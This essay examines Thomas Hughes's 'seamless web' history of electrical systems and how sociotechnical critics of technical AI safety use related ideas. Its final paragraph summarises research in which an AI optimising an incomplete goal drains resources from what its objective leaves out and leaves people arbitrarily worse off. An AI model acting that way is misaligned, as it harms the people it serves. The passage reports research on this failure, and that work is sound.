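# Thomas Hughes's "seamless web" and the sociotechnical critique of purely technical AI safety

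## What did Thomas Hughes mean by a "seamless web"?

Thomas Parke Hughes (1923–2014) was an American historian of technology, best known for his work on the spread of electric power through the United States and Europe. He trained as a mechanical engineer, took a doctorate in modern European history in 1953, taught for two decades at the University of Pennsylvania and helped to found the Society for the History of Technology, according to Zachary (2014), in *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes*. He used "seamless web" to describe systems whose technical, economic, political and scientific elements people make together, so that no one can understand any of them apart from the others. Such systems are called sociotechnical because their technologies, people, organisations and rules work together and shape one another.

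Hughes studied power grids and ships' compasses, but a similar argument now recurs in debates about artificial intelligence. Technical AI safety is work that makes AI safer by changing or testing models and the software around them. Its critics argue that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of models, people, firms and rules. Whether Hughes's history supports them depends on what he claimed, which is easiest to see by comparing his work with the kind of history he wanted to replace.

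### Histories of machines alone

Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, an essay for the US National Academy of Engineering, called the older approach "internalist" because its historians described machines and processes in detail and left out almost everything else. His main example was *A History of Technology*, which Oxford University Press published in five volumes in the 1950s. Its chapters followed engineering categories, so the one on generating electricity moved from the discoveries of Volta and Faraday through a succession of better generators. The editors dealt with society in an essay at the end, on technology's "social consequences". A reader would conclude that invention happens in isolation from society and affects it only once the work is finished.

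Hughes linked this way of writing to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and causes social change. He recalled meeting this belief as a student, when his engineering professors dismissed politics as irrational and irrelevant. Part of his worry was that young engineers who absorbed such histories would be unlikely to think about political and social factors when they designed things.

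Other historians had already made part of this argument. Lynn White, writing in 1962 about medieval farming, treated the heavy plough as one part of a system. The plough needed eight oxen and few peasants owned eight, so villagers pooled their animals and land and decided together when to plant. Hughes admired this account but noticed that it still traced causes in one direction, from the plough to the manor. In Louis Hunter's 1949 history of American steamboats, the surroundings shaped the technology. Robert Fulton's business tried to run boats of the Hudson River type on the Mississippi, with deep, narrow hulls and efficient low-pressure engines. By 1818 local builders had beaten it with broad, shallow boats and less efficient high-pressure engines. Those engines were lighter, muddy water did not foul them, and the wood they burned was cheap. Which engine was better depended partly on the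 river, and Hughes took from Hunter the lesson that no single engineering solution is best everywhere.

### Systems and the people who build them

Hughes studied large technical systems, wide networks of devices and organisations that a historian can treat as single units. *Networks of Power* (1983) follows electrification from 1880 to 1930, starting with Edison's inventions and then covering their transfer abroad and the problems of growth. By 1991, his list of the interacting parts of an electrical system included turbines, dynamos (generators), high-voltage grids, utility managers, university engineering departments, investment banks, regulators and public opinion.

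Hughes called the people who join such parts together system builders. They are the inventors, engineers, managers and financiers who preside over a system at different stages of its growth. Hughes (1989), in *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of *American Genesis*, used Henry Ford as the familiar example. The public saw an assembly line, but Ford's system also included blast furnaces, railways, mines, and organisations for finance, labour and sales. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity supply, likewise worked with dams, control centres and brokerage houses as well as dynamos. Edison similarly described his own task, in a remark that *Edison to Enron* credits to Hughes's 1983 book, as inventing devices "each adapted for use with every other, and all forming a comprehensive system".

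Hughes's point is partly that a historian of electricity should include the banks. The image of a seamless web further implies that a bank's concerns and an engineer's can both shape the same component.

### Edison's lamp

The clearest case is Edison's light bulb, which he developed between 1877 and 1882. He was competing with gas, which was supplied from a central works and let customers light or put out each burner separately. Edison wanted to offer the same service and believed he had to match the price of gas light, as MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) explain from Hughes's research in *Introductory essay*, which opens their collection on the social shaping of technology.

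Vincenti (1995) worked through the consequences in *The Technical Shaping of Technology*. The arc lamps then coming into use in streets and large halls were wired in series on a single loop, so the same current ran through all of them and one switch turned them all on or off. Lamps that people can switch separately need a parallel circuit, in which each lamp sits like a rung on a ladder between two supply wires. Every lamp then gets about the same voltage, and the wires near the dynamo have to carry the combined current of all the lamps.

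Two laws govern what happens next. Ohm's law gives the current I through a resistance R at a voltage V:

I = V / R

Joule's law gives the power P that the current delivers there:

P = R × I², or equally P = V × I

In the lamp, P is the light and heat that the customer pays for. In the supply wires it is waste.

The resistance of a lamp's filament, the thread that glows, greatly affects how much copper the supply wires need. Suppose a lamp uses 100 watts (the figures here are illustrative and do not come from Edison's records). With a filament of 1 ohm, it draws 10 amperes at 10 volts. With a filament of 100 ohms, it draws 1 ampere at 100 volts. The power lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so the first lamp causes a hundred times the loss in the same wire. To bring that loss down to the second lamp's level, the supplier must cut the wire's resistance to a hundredth, which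 for a given length takes a hundred times as much copper.

If a hundred of these lamps are 200 metres from the dynamo, and the wires lose a tenth as much power as the lamps use, the low-resistance lamps need about 24 tonnes of copper and the high-resistance lamps about 240 kilograms.

Edison and an associate reportedly made an estimate of this kind and found that low-resistance lamps would need so much copper that the system would be too expensive to compete. Joseph Swan in England and others were working mostly on low-resistance lamps. Edison chose high resistance instead, which Hughes called Edison's "eureka moment", and then searched at length for a suitable filament material. The price of copper had helped determine the filament's resistance. The same reasoning applied to the dynamo, which had to hold a constant voltage as the current varied so that turning off a lamp in one room would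 not change the light in another.

Vincenti wrote as a modern engineer who knew the answer, and he said plainly that Edison reached it haltingly, so his argument shows what constrained the design rather than how Edison thought it through. In one well-known note Edison gave his aim as the "exact imitation of all done by gas", but he began the notebook containing it in January 1881, after the lamp's main features were settled. The historians Robert Friedel and Paul Israel did find, from a wider study, that gas guided him throughout. Copper's price constrained the design only because Ohm's and Joule's laws left Edison no way around it, which matters in a later dispute about how literally to take the web.

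### Sperry's compass and the reverse salient

Hughes's first book was a biography of the American inventor Elmer Sperry, and he drew another of his main ideas from Sperry's gyrocompass. Hughes traced the compass of 1910 to changes in ships, whereas earlier writers had presented it as an isolated invention. Over the previous decades, builders had replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and fitted electric motors and lights. The magnetic effects of the iron and the motors threw off magnetic compasses. Meanwhile, better guns and powder had lengthened the range at which warships fired, so a small error in bearing led to a large miss. Sperry and several rivals worked on the problem with money that an arms race had made available. By the eve of the First World War, they had produced compasses that used the earth's rotation instead of magnetism.

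The old compass was what Hughes called a reverse salient, a part of a growing system that has fallen behind and holds back the rest. The phrase comes from military maps, where an advancing front line can bend backwards around a spot the enemy still holds. According to Spinuzzi (2004), in *Reading :: Networks of Power*, Hughes preferred the term to "bottleneck" and thought reverse salients usually grow out of accidents and coincidences that a system's managers fail to foresee or cannot counter in time. The compass problem fits this account because it was an unintended effect of building ships with iron hulls. Another example was the high cost of sending direct current over a distance, which became a problem for Edison's network once it had succeeded.

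Hughes thought that most inventions probably come from attempts to correct reverse salients, the parts of a system that lag behind the rest. MacKenzie and Wajcman point out that this idea makes sense only if the system has a goal, because a part can lag only in relation to what someone wants the whole system to do. In electricity supply that goal was usually commercial, while for a navy it was to hit distant ships.

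So far this account of the compass has been about hardware, and Hughes himself said that it presumed too narrow a model. Sperry could seldom find an established manufacturer willing to give up a product line in which it had invested skill and capital, so he often had to create a company along with the device. Hughes wrote that anyone who reads Sperry's papers sees that he drew no distinctions among the technical, the economic and the institutional. Sperry "wove a seamless web of technology and institutional change". In this passage the phrase describes how one inventor worked, and it would take a different sort of evidence to show that politics had shaped the equipment itself.

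### London and Chicago

Hughes found that evidence in London. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single electricity system fed by several large stations. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations (the same essay later says 75), and the stations averaged a little over 5,000 kilowatts each. Between them, the utilities ran 49 types of supply system at 10 frequencies, with 32 voltage levels for transmission and 24 for distribution. Hughes remarked that a Londoner might make toast, light an office, walk home under street lamps and read in the evening, all on different kinds of electricity.

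This was expensive. London's load factor was low, meaning that average demand was small compared with the peak the stations had to be able to meet, so costly machinery often stood idle. A supplier that covers a wide area can keep its machinery busier because its customers want power at different hours. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's concept of that name, gives this as a reason why grids and power plants grew so large. London's many small suppliers could not spread the load this way, so their costs stayed high, and Londoners used little electricity compared with people in big American and German cities.

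Hughes considered and rejected the internalist explanations, which would place the fault in the machines or the science. British physics had great prestige, and the newer universities taught electrical engineering courses comparable to American and German ones. London's stations were small, but contemporaries thought them very well designed, and their engineers bought American and German equipment.

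The engineers blamed Parliament, which had passed a series of laws on electricity supply since 1882. Their professional body, the Institution of Electrical Engineers, wanted economics alone to set the limits of a supply area, and it objected to "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". These were the boundaries of vestries, parishes and counties, the traditional units of British local government. Local authorities expected to regulate the electricity companies in their areas and perhaps to buy them. They could do neither if a company's power plant stood in one district and its transformers in another. The law protected local control by confining each system to a small area, which kept the stations small. A political attachment to local government had therefore determined the size and number of London's generators. Hughes called this the "value construction of technology".

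The argument works by elimination. It counts against the idea that British engineers were simply worse, but it shows less convincingly that local government was the only cause. Hughes's 1989 chapter also mentions a commercial difference. Insull liked to show charts in which London's suppliers sold a small output at high prices and wide profit margins, while Chicago did the opposite, and he kept cutting prices to sell more. Some of London's backwardness may therefore have come from the way its companies chose to make money, although small protected districts would have encouraged that choice.

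Hughes compared Berlin with Chicago and London. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), Berlin and Chicago each had a few large power stations in the centre, while London had small ones scattered across the metropolitan area. Spinuzzi reports that Hughes thought technology mattered more than politics in Chicago, politics mattered more in London, and the two mattered equally in Germany. Some of Hughes's readers think that anyone who takes the seamless web seriously shouldn't rank technology and politics.

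### Momentum

Parliament could shape London's power stations, yet people often feel that technology shapes their lives. Hughes explained this with technological momentum, the thesis that society can shape a system more easily when it is young, and that the system shapes society more as it grows. Engineers learn the skills it needs, manufacturers build factories for its parts, and investors tie up their money in it. Hughes compared the result to the inertia of a moving body, and attributed most of it to the organisations and people with a stake in the system rather than to the hardware.

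The timing in London fits this account, because Parliament began to legislate in 1882, when Edison was only just completing his system and hardly anyone had invested in the industry. A law passed then could decide what sort of stations companies would build, whereas the same law a few decades later would have faced opposition from owners, employees and customers with something to lose.

On Hughes's account of momentum, then, determinism is partly right. Old systems do constrain people, but their power comes from commitments that people made earlier and can sometimes undo. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1985 interview, describes Hughes as convinced that technology is "quite tamable" and cites as evidence the small-town councils in Victorian England that delayed electrification for years. The delay showed that people could control the technology, but it also left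 their towns without electric light.

### Where science comes in

In 1986 Hughes published an essay in *Social Studies of Science* called "The Seamless Web: Technology, Science, Etcetera, Etcetera". The subtitle adds science to the story of Edison and copper. People often picture science as coming before technology and supplying it with knowledge, and Hughes returned to that picture in 1991. Its most influential advocate was Vannevar Bush, who organised American science during the Second World War and argued that basic research builds up the knowledge from which new products are later drawn. Hughes countered Bush with the findings of other historians. Edwin Layton had argued that scientific knowledge is not enough to design a working device. Vincenti had shown from the history of aircraft that engineers develop their own experimental methods, partly to get design data where no usable theory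 exists.

Hughes's example from the wartime atomic bomb project is weaker than the London one. Its staff disagreed about how to cool the reactors that made plutonium. The engineers, especially those from the chemical company DuPont, relied on experience and wanted to use helium or air. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had once patented a liquid-metal refrigerator with Einstein, wanted liquid bismuth. Eugene Wigner, another physicist, recommended water based on theoretical analysis, and the project eventually used it. Hughes concluded that professional background shaped each position, which seems right. But people's training can explain their proposals without explaining which one works, and Hughes did not explain why the project chose water. It may have done so because Wigner's physics was sound.

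### The warning about technical fixes

Hughes wrote the 1991 essay for engineers, and he ended it by advising them to stop presenting technological change to the public and policymakers as a matter of solving technical problems. He warned that this reductionist view often leads to "unworkable technical fixes" for problems in complex, many-sided systems. He wanted engineering schools to make the history of technology compulsory, because he thought the political or social part of a problem is "often the core constituent" of what an engineer has to deal with.

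Both statements contain the word "often", and the essay gives no count of fixes that failed. The example of London makes Hughes's meaning clear enough. A more efficient dynamo would have lowered the cost of a unit of electricity at each station, but the same parish boundaries would still have divided the city's 65 utilities.

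## How strong is the claim, and what did other scholars object?

Hughes blamed parish boundaries for London's small power stations. He had to distinguish law from engineering to do this, which doesn't fit well with the image of a seamless web. He used the image to make stronger claims in some places than in others, and whether it is right depends on which claim he was making.

### Three claims in one phrase

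The most modest claim is that system builders mix technical and non-technical reasoning in their work. A stronger claim is that no single kind of factor explains how a system developed. The strongest is that scholars should stop using the categories "technical" and "social".

Sperry's papers support the claim about working habits. So does research on missile guidance by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, which Hughes summarised in 1991. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued the greatest possible accuracy, partly because its staff were well equipped to solve that problem. Other laboratories, working with government agencies, put reliability and cost first. MacKenzie also found that the guidance engineers who spoke most articulately about the mixture of technical and non-technical factors tended to be more successful. But technical and non-technical factors can still be distinct when an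 engineer considers them together.

In his 1991 essay, Hughes argued mostly for the claim about causes. He took one example from the business historian Alfred Chandler. The managers of Standard Oil used a legal device, the trust, to control a loose federation of 40 companies, and then concentrated about a quarter of the world's kerosene production in three large refineries. This made kerosene far cheaper to produce, and the saving depended on both the refining technology and the legal arrangement that let managers use it at that scale. In his conclusion, Hughes criticised histories that ignore the "interacting technical, economic, political, and social components" of technological change, though he still listed these as four kinds of component.

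The best support for the boldest claim is the abstract of Hughes's 1986 essay, where he spoke of eliminating categories. His own explanation of London is evidence against it, because a historian who had eliminated the two categories could not have concluded that the legislation was at fault rather than the engineering. Edison's lamp is also evidence against it, because copper could become cheaper but Ohm's law could not change. A historian can therefore tell the elements of a system apart even when they depend on one another.

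*The Social Construction*, a University of Missouri–St. Louis course page, presents a milder version of the claim about categories, in which the seamless web is a rule against distinguishing society, technology, science and politics *a priori*, meaning before looking at the evidence. That rule is much easier to defend. A historian who assumed from the start that London had an engineering problem would have looked in the wrong place, but the rule still allows historians to sort the causes afterwards.

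### Hughes's model of a growing system

Hughes set out his general theory in "The Evolution of Large Technological Systems", a chapter in *The Social Construction of Technological Systems* (1987), which he edited with the sociologists Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch. Joerges's *High variability discourse in the history and sociology of large technical systems* (1999) quotes the chapter's much-repeated opening, where Hughes counts even a coal mine as part of a system because people adapt it to the system's needs.

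In the chapter, Hughes still separated a system from its environment, which is roughly the things that affect the system or depend on it but that it does not control. He also separated people from equipment. *Characteristics of Technological Systems*, a set of Montana State University course slides based on Hughes's ideas, says that people in a system, unlike the objects, are free to move, change and make mistakes.

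Systems in this model pass through overlapping phases. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting's *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* lists them as invention, expansion, growth, momentum and style. Style is the local character a technology takes on, such as London's many small stations. As a system expands, it tends to absorb parts of its environment. *Momentum* gives the example of large companies that buy their smaller suppliers and try to control the unions representing their workers. Each purchase removes a source of uncertainty and gives more people a stake in keeping the system as it is.

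*Systems approach* (2010), a set of TU Delft lecture slides, lists mass, velocity and direction as the three parts of momentum in Hughes's theory. Mass consists of machines and the organisations, money and skills committed to them. Velocity is the system's rate of growth, and direction is the set of goals it serves. In physics, momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, so knowing both lets us calculate how hard a push would stop a body. Hughes offered no such measurements. His theory gives a reason to expect old systems to resist change, but we can't use it to predict how much political effort would overcome that resistance.

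A mature system can look as if it runs itself, but in Hughes's view systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum" (quoted in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, a Fandom page of reading notes on the 1987 book). Bijker and Law (1992), in *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, deny that technologies have any "inherent momentum". This mostly doesn't contradict Hughes, who placed the momentum in commitments rather than in the machines.

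The thesis of momentum is also hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the seamless web. Nobody could state, let alone test, the idea that influence shifts from society to the system as the system ages unless they could tell the two apart.

### Bicycles

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) brought an approach from the sociology of science to the study of technology. They borrowed the sociologist David Bloor's rule that true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way. For example, a sociologist who uses social causes to explain why some physicists believed in N-rays, which do not exist, should not say that physicists accepted X-rays because X-rays exist. Applied to machines, the rule means that sociologists must explain why a design succeeded, rather than use its success as an explanation.

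Their main example was the bicycle. Sporting young men enjoyed the danger of the high-wheeled bicycle, while women and older men found it unsafe, so the same machine was a success to one group and a failure to others. Pinch and Bijker called this "interpretative flexibility". "Closure" is the process by which the disagreement ends and one design prevails. Air-filled tyres, for example, began as a remedy for vibration. Racing cyclists did not regard vibration as a problem, but they came to accept the tyres when they proved fast on the track.

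This approach separates the social from the technical and looks for explanations on the social side, so it fits poorly with Hughes's claim that no single kind of factor is enough. Hughes was friendly to the bicycle study but asked how many people would follow Pinch and Bijker in seeing technology as "congealed social interests". The tyres show why someone might hesitate. Racing cyclists' interest in speed explains why they cared about the result, but that interest favoured the tyres only because they were faster.

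### An electric car

Philip Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes strong and mild constructivism from actor-network theory, the approach of Michel Callon, John Law and Bruno Latour, who went furthest in doing away with the categories. Callon's *Society in the Making*, another chapter of the 1987 book, credits Hughes with the seamless web and applies the idea to a French plan for an electric car.

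In the early 1970s, engineers at the state electricity company, EDF, designed both the electric car and a society to go with it. In their plan, city dwellers would stop treating cars as status symbols. Ministries would subsidise towns that adopted electric transport, an electrical company would develop the motor and batteries, and Renault would only assemble the chassis and bodies. Fuel cells would later open the market for private cars, if someone found a safe catalyst cheaper than platinum.

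For three years hardly anyone challenged the plan. Then the cheap catalysts quickly became contaminated, which ruined the fuel cells. Renault's engineers pointed out that another proposed power source, the zinc-air battery, would need a national network of service stations to change its electrolyte. Protests against the car also died down. By the 1980s there was no market for the vehicle.

Callon called such a collection of people and things an actor network, and he did not rank its members or sort them by their nature. In his account, a campaigner for public transport mattered as much as a rechargeable battery. He also dropped Hughes's distinction between system and environment, and believed he was taking Hughes's analysis "a step further". Law took a similar approach to Portuguese navigators, who had to manage winds and currents as well as sailors and kings. Latour later described a mechanical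 door-closer as doing the work of a porter.

The electric car is good evidence against a sociology that leaves out catalysts. Callon noted that the theories of two leading French sociologists implied opposite futures for the car, and that a cheap, durable catalyst might have vindicated the one who turned out wrong. But Callon's own account still distinguishes the technical from the social. He asks how anyone could describe the link between a fuel cell and a motor except in terms of electric currents or electromagnetic forces. He also says that the engineers had to ask whether users' expectations, Renault's interests or the longevity of platinum would be easiest to change. Unlike Renault's interests, the longevity of platinum could not be changed by negotiation.

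Hughes's idea of momentum suggests another explanation for the failure. Petrol cars already had factories, filling stations and millions of owners, and they survived a sudden rise in the price of oil. On that view, a better catalyst might not have been enough. We can't tell from one failed project which explanation is right.

### Builders, users and the people harmed

In the 1987 chapter, Hughes wrote that a system builder can "force unity from diversity", and that this often involves "the destruction of alternative systems". Joerges heard a heroic and rather martial tone in such passages and in the research that followed. He found that these studies tend to credit successes to named individuals and blame failures on "the system". They also tend to equate a system with the large organisation that runs it, such as the telephone network with the Bell company, and so overlook users.

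Louis Galambos, another contributor to the field, offered the practical defence that writing a director's name is easier than describing an office. That explains why historians name directors, but not why they attach so few of those names to failures. A better reply is that the theory can include users, even if its practitioners neglected them. Ruth Schwartz Cowan's chapter in the 1987 book started from the "consumption junction", the point at which a consumer chooses between competing technologies, and worked outwards. Historians could use the same approach to study people who never chose a technology but live beside its power stations.

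The political theorist Langdon Winner was more worried about consequences. In his 1993 essay *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, he argued that social constructivists explain how technologies arise but almost totally disregard how those technologies then affect people's sense of self, their communities and their everyday lives. He did not object to studying social origins. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he had described attention to them as a "needed corrective" to naive determinism, while warning that it could lead people to think that technical things do not matter at all.

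Winner's criticism applies more to Pinch and Bijker than to Hughes. Their method begins with the groups who fought over a design, so it tends to miss people who had no say in it. Hughes's concept of momentum, by contrast, is partly about what systems do to societies. Even so, Hughes judged London's electricity mainly by its cost and how much people used, the measures a utility manager would choose.

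### Boundaries and explanations

Callon's complaint about the line between system and environment has some force. If control marks the boundary, then Parliament was outside the system, because London's electricity companies did not control it. Yet Hughes counted regulatory laws, and in 1991 even public opinion, among a system's components. He never settled on one rule. Callon granted that Hughes avoided most of the trouble by using the idea of a system pragmatically and constantly tracing connections across the boundary. Historians can draw the line in different places depending on whether they want to know why electricity was expensive or who breathed the smoke, as long as they say where they drew it.

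A more damaging complaint is that treating everything as connected explains nothing. Bijker and Law reply that any model is a "statement of priorities", a bet that some things matter more than others for a certain purpose. But they also write that there is "no real way of distinguishing" the world of engineering from the social world, although their own opening example suggests that the two can be distinguished.

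The example is the collapse of an elevated highway in Oakland, California, in the October 1989 earthquake. The concrete pillars had vertical reinforcing rods but no additional spiral ones. Engineers knew this and worried about it, but the authorities had postponed strengthening the structure for lack of funds, which resulted from political decisions about taxation and electoral priorities. Each step is a different kind of fact, and the explanation works because Bijker and Law keep the steps separate. It also shows two places where someone could have intervened, by adding steel or by voting to fund it.

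The complaint therefore defeats the proposal to drop the categories, but not the claim about causes. That claim also allows one factor to explain most of a particular difference. No single factor explains how London got electricity, but legislation may explain most of the difference between London and Chicago if the engineering in the two cities was about equally good. This is why Hughes could compare the weight of politics and technology in different cities without contradicting his view that every system needs both.

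### When competition decides

The political scientist Allan Dafoe defended part of technological determinism in a 2015 paper. He observed that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another, when it could describe a family of serious claims about how far technology shapes society and develops independently of anyone's wishes. He proposed a mechanism, "military–economic adaptationism", in which economic and military competition forces societies onto particular technical paths. Societies that decline a technology that gives a large competitive advantage risk losing out to those that adopt it. Dafoe thought that constructivists and determinists could both be right at different scales. A close study of one invention will find many choices and accidents, while a comparison of many societies may show that competition removed most of the alternatives.

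Hughes's cases fit this quite well. A navy that kept its faulty magnetic compasses would have risked missing an enemy that could hit back, so the arms race left little choice about whether to replace them, but more about who would build the replacement. London's electricity suppliers, by contrast, worked in small protected districts, where an expensive way of generating electricity survived for decades.

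Dafoe's argument limits Bijker and Law's view that technologies "might have been otherwise". Other designs may have been possible, but a firm or country under enough competitive pressure could not have adopted them without falling behind its rivals. The argument is a weaker objection to Hughes, because competition is itself partly a political arrangement, which Parliament weakened in London by drawing boundaries. Competition can also favour different machines in different places. The steamboats that survived it on the Mississippi were not the kind that had succeeded on the Hudson.

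## Which critics of technical AI safety use the idea, and is their target real?

Critics of technical AI safety rarely cite Hughes. Two scholars have applied his theory to AI in detail, but they wrote about industry and policy. The better-known critics took their view from studies of workplaces and accidents. The phrase "seamless web" does not seem to appear in writing on AI safety, although some critics describe AI in almost the same terms.

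### AI as a large technical system

Economists often call AI a "general purpose technology", a single invention, like the electric dynamo, that many industries adopt as a component. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) argued in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* that this term describes AI badly and that AI is better seen as a large technical system in Hughes's sense.

Part of their case was that few firms used AI. In a US survey covering 2017, no single AI technique was being used or tested by as many as 3% of firms. That evidence predates today's chatbots and is now out of date. Their other argument holds up better. They divided AI into algorithms, computing power and data, and pointed out that progress in one often depends on progress in the others. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, need both more accurate algorithms and fast chips that don't drain the battery.

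Vannuccini and Prytkova found reverse salients in all three parts. For data, nobody had settled who owned it or how to trade it. For computing power, the standard chips did not suit modern AI. For algorithms, developers sought accuracy by making models bigger, and each increase gained them less. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about 100 times as many as models launched two years earlier. The chip and algorithm problems also depended on each other, much as Edison's filament and copper wires did. A chip designed for one kind of algorithm is expensive to develop and loses its value if programmers move on to another.

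The system builders in this account are mainly large technology companies. They also include governments, non-profit organisations and the online workers who label data and check results, though these have less power. Momentum comes from press coverage, expectations of success and the number of firms joining in. This is flimsier than momentum in Hughes's sense, and Vannuccini and Prytkova accepted that it might fade along with the hype. The revised version, *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2024, *Journal of Information Technology*), described the industry as "rapidly ossifying", which is closer to Hughes's meaning.

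Vannuccini and Prytkova read Hughes carefully, but even they did not adopt the strongest version of the seamless web. In their 2021 paper, they called reverse salients "dimensions of purely technological nature", although one of their examples, the ownership of data, is a legal problem.

They discussed safety only in passing. They observed that flaws in early AI products gave new organisations a reason to enter the industry and fix them. They also suspected that companies set up ethics boards as a concession so that they could keep control of the design. But the reverse salients they discussed hold back AI's growth and efficiency rather than its safety, and their advice concerns competition, data markets and research funding.

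### A welfare-fraud algorithm

Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, come closer to the safety debate. They cite Hughes's 1987 chapter once, in a list of works on sociotechnical systems. They take their own account from philosophers of technology, who divide such systems into technologies, people and institutions, meaning rules, including laws and informal customs.

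Their main example is an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Engineers can test whether it is fair, but there are several measures of fairness, and they conflict. One might require that innocent people in every group face the same risk of a false accusation, while another might require that accusations be equally reliable for every group. To choose between measures, the agency has to know who is most vulnerable to a wrong decision.

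Even a well-chosen measure would not by itself make the agency's decisions fair. Fairness also depends on whether civil servants may overrule the algorithm, whether managers care more about catching fraud or avoiding unjust accusations, and whether citizens can appeal. The danger is real, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed when a tax agency's AI system wrongly placed many citizens in high-risk categories. A paper in the journal issue introduced by Kudina and van de Poel's article discusses the scandal.

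They also note that an AI system, unlike older systems, can have technical parts that learn for themselves. A power grid adapts to its surroundings because people adapt it. Van de Poel therefore adds two elements to the usual list, "artificial agents" and the "technical rules" that govern their interactions. If machines as well as people can change how a system behaves, Hughes's history of electricity is an incomplete guide to AI.

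Other recent citations are equally brief and have less to do with safety. Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) studies essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and mentions Hughes in a list of scholars. *AI is (not) the new* (2026), on the cultural effects of generative AI, lists the 1987 chapter in its references.

### Coal mines and hospitals

The best-known short statement of the sociotechnical case is *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), by Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. They observed that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Governments were also starting to spend money, including £100 million in the United Kingdom. Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing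 technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions" and wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach" could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarised this as an argument against a "narrow technical approach". Neither the summary nor the article's opening argument mentions Hughes. But Lazar did not want to abandon technical work. At a Stanford meeting he helped to organise in November 2023, he called for deep technical work combined with an equally good understanding of incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

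Chen and Metcalf come closest to Hughes's wording in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief that the non-profit institute Data & Society published in May 2024. They write that nobody can understand either the social or the technical without the other, and that technology and society are "inextricable". But they name Hughes only in a footnote, as a co-editor of the 1987 volume.

Chen and Metcalf trace the idea instead to the Tavistock Institute, a British research organisation founded after the Second World War. A coal-mine owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontented miners slowed down and cancelled the gains. The miners had worked in small, stable teams, each responsible for its own tunnel and paid by the weight of coal. The new machines needed many people at once, which broke up the teams and made it hard for miners to see what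 they had contributed. Tavistock's researchers concluded that the owner had to treat the machinery and the miners' social life as one "socio-technical system".

*Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) also traces the term to coal mining, citing a 1951 study published two decades before Hughes's first book. Safety engineering is another source. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points to that field's long use of sociotechnical methods, and Roel Dobbe relies on the field in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

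What the critics notice depends partly on which tradition they draw on. The Tavistock researchers studied how workplaces adapt to new machines, while Hughes studied how financiers, engineers and politicians decided which machines to build. Chen and Metcalf's hospital example belongs to the Tavistock tradition. Duke University Hospital introduced a machine-learning system to help staff detect sepsis, a dangerous and hard-to-diagnose condition. Its designers had considered doctors' expertise, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of using the system and interpreting its results. Researchers found that it succeeded partly because these staff repaired the disruption it caused to hospital routines.

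In another of Chen and Metcalf's examples, OpenAI wanted a safety tool that would recognise and remove toxic language from GPT-3's output. To train it, the company used an outsourcing firm in Kenya, whose poorly paid workers had to read and label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. The tool was meant to protect users, but making it exposed these workers to the same material. An engineer who tested only the finished model would not have seen this harm.

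In practice, Chen and Metcalf treat the social and technical sides as separable. They describe sociotechnical analysis as a complement to technical analysis, which answers questions such as whether the code works. They also defend a distinction between studying a system before and after its release, though they grant that some scholars would object.

### Does anyone think safety is purely technical?

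Critics often describe AI safety as a field that studies only models. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from past disasters, most AI safety research tries to make components more reliable, sets them higher performance requirements, or carries out audits without considering how these lead to safety. At the Stanford workshop, the computer scientist Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI act in line with human interests, often wrongly assumes that humans share a single set of desires.

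These are mostly claims about what researchers work on, which can differ from what they believe. London's electrical engineers spent their careers on machinery and still blamed Parliament for the state of the city's electricity supply. An AI researcher can likewise study models full-time and think regulation matters more.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety researchers. According to Valenzuela and Harding's summary, Ahmed's talk on the project described AI safety as an "epistemic culture", a community with its own terminology, founding texts and claims to knowledge. This community has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. It also overlaps with the rationalist movement, which grew up around online forums devoted to better reasoning.

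Ahmed identified four activities that sustain the community: online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research, and prize competitions. One forum accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts, and partly takes the place of an academic journal. Such a close-knit group could easily overlook outsiders' concerns. But the research Ahmed described was conceptual as well as technical, and forecasting and careers advice aren't attempts to fix a model. The study supports the complaint that the community is too uniform better than it supports the complaint that its members think safety is purely technical.

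A mathematical result from the field itself supports the critics. Suppose a person cares about several independent things, and a machine's goal includes only some of them. The machine can keep improving its score by taking resources from whatever the goal leaves out. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that, under mild assumptions, this eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied the same mathematics to a group of people who each care about something different. If developers ignore what one person cares about, that person ends up worse off than before. The result may fail if people's interests overlap, because a system that serves one person would then partly serve another.

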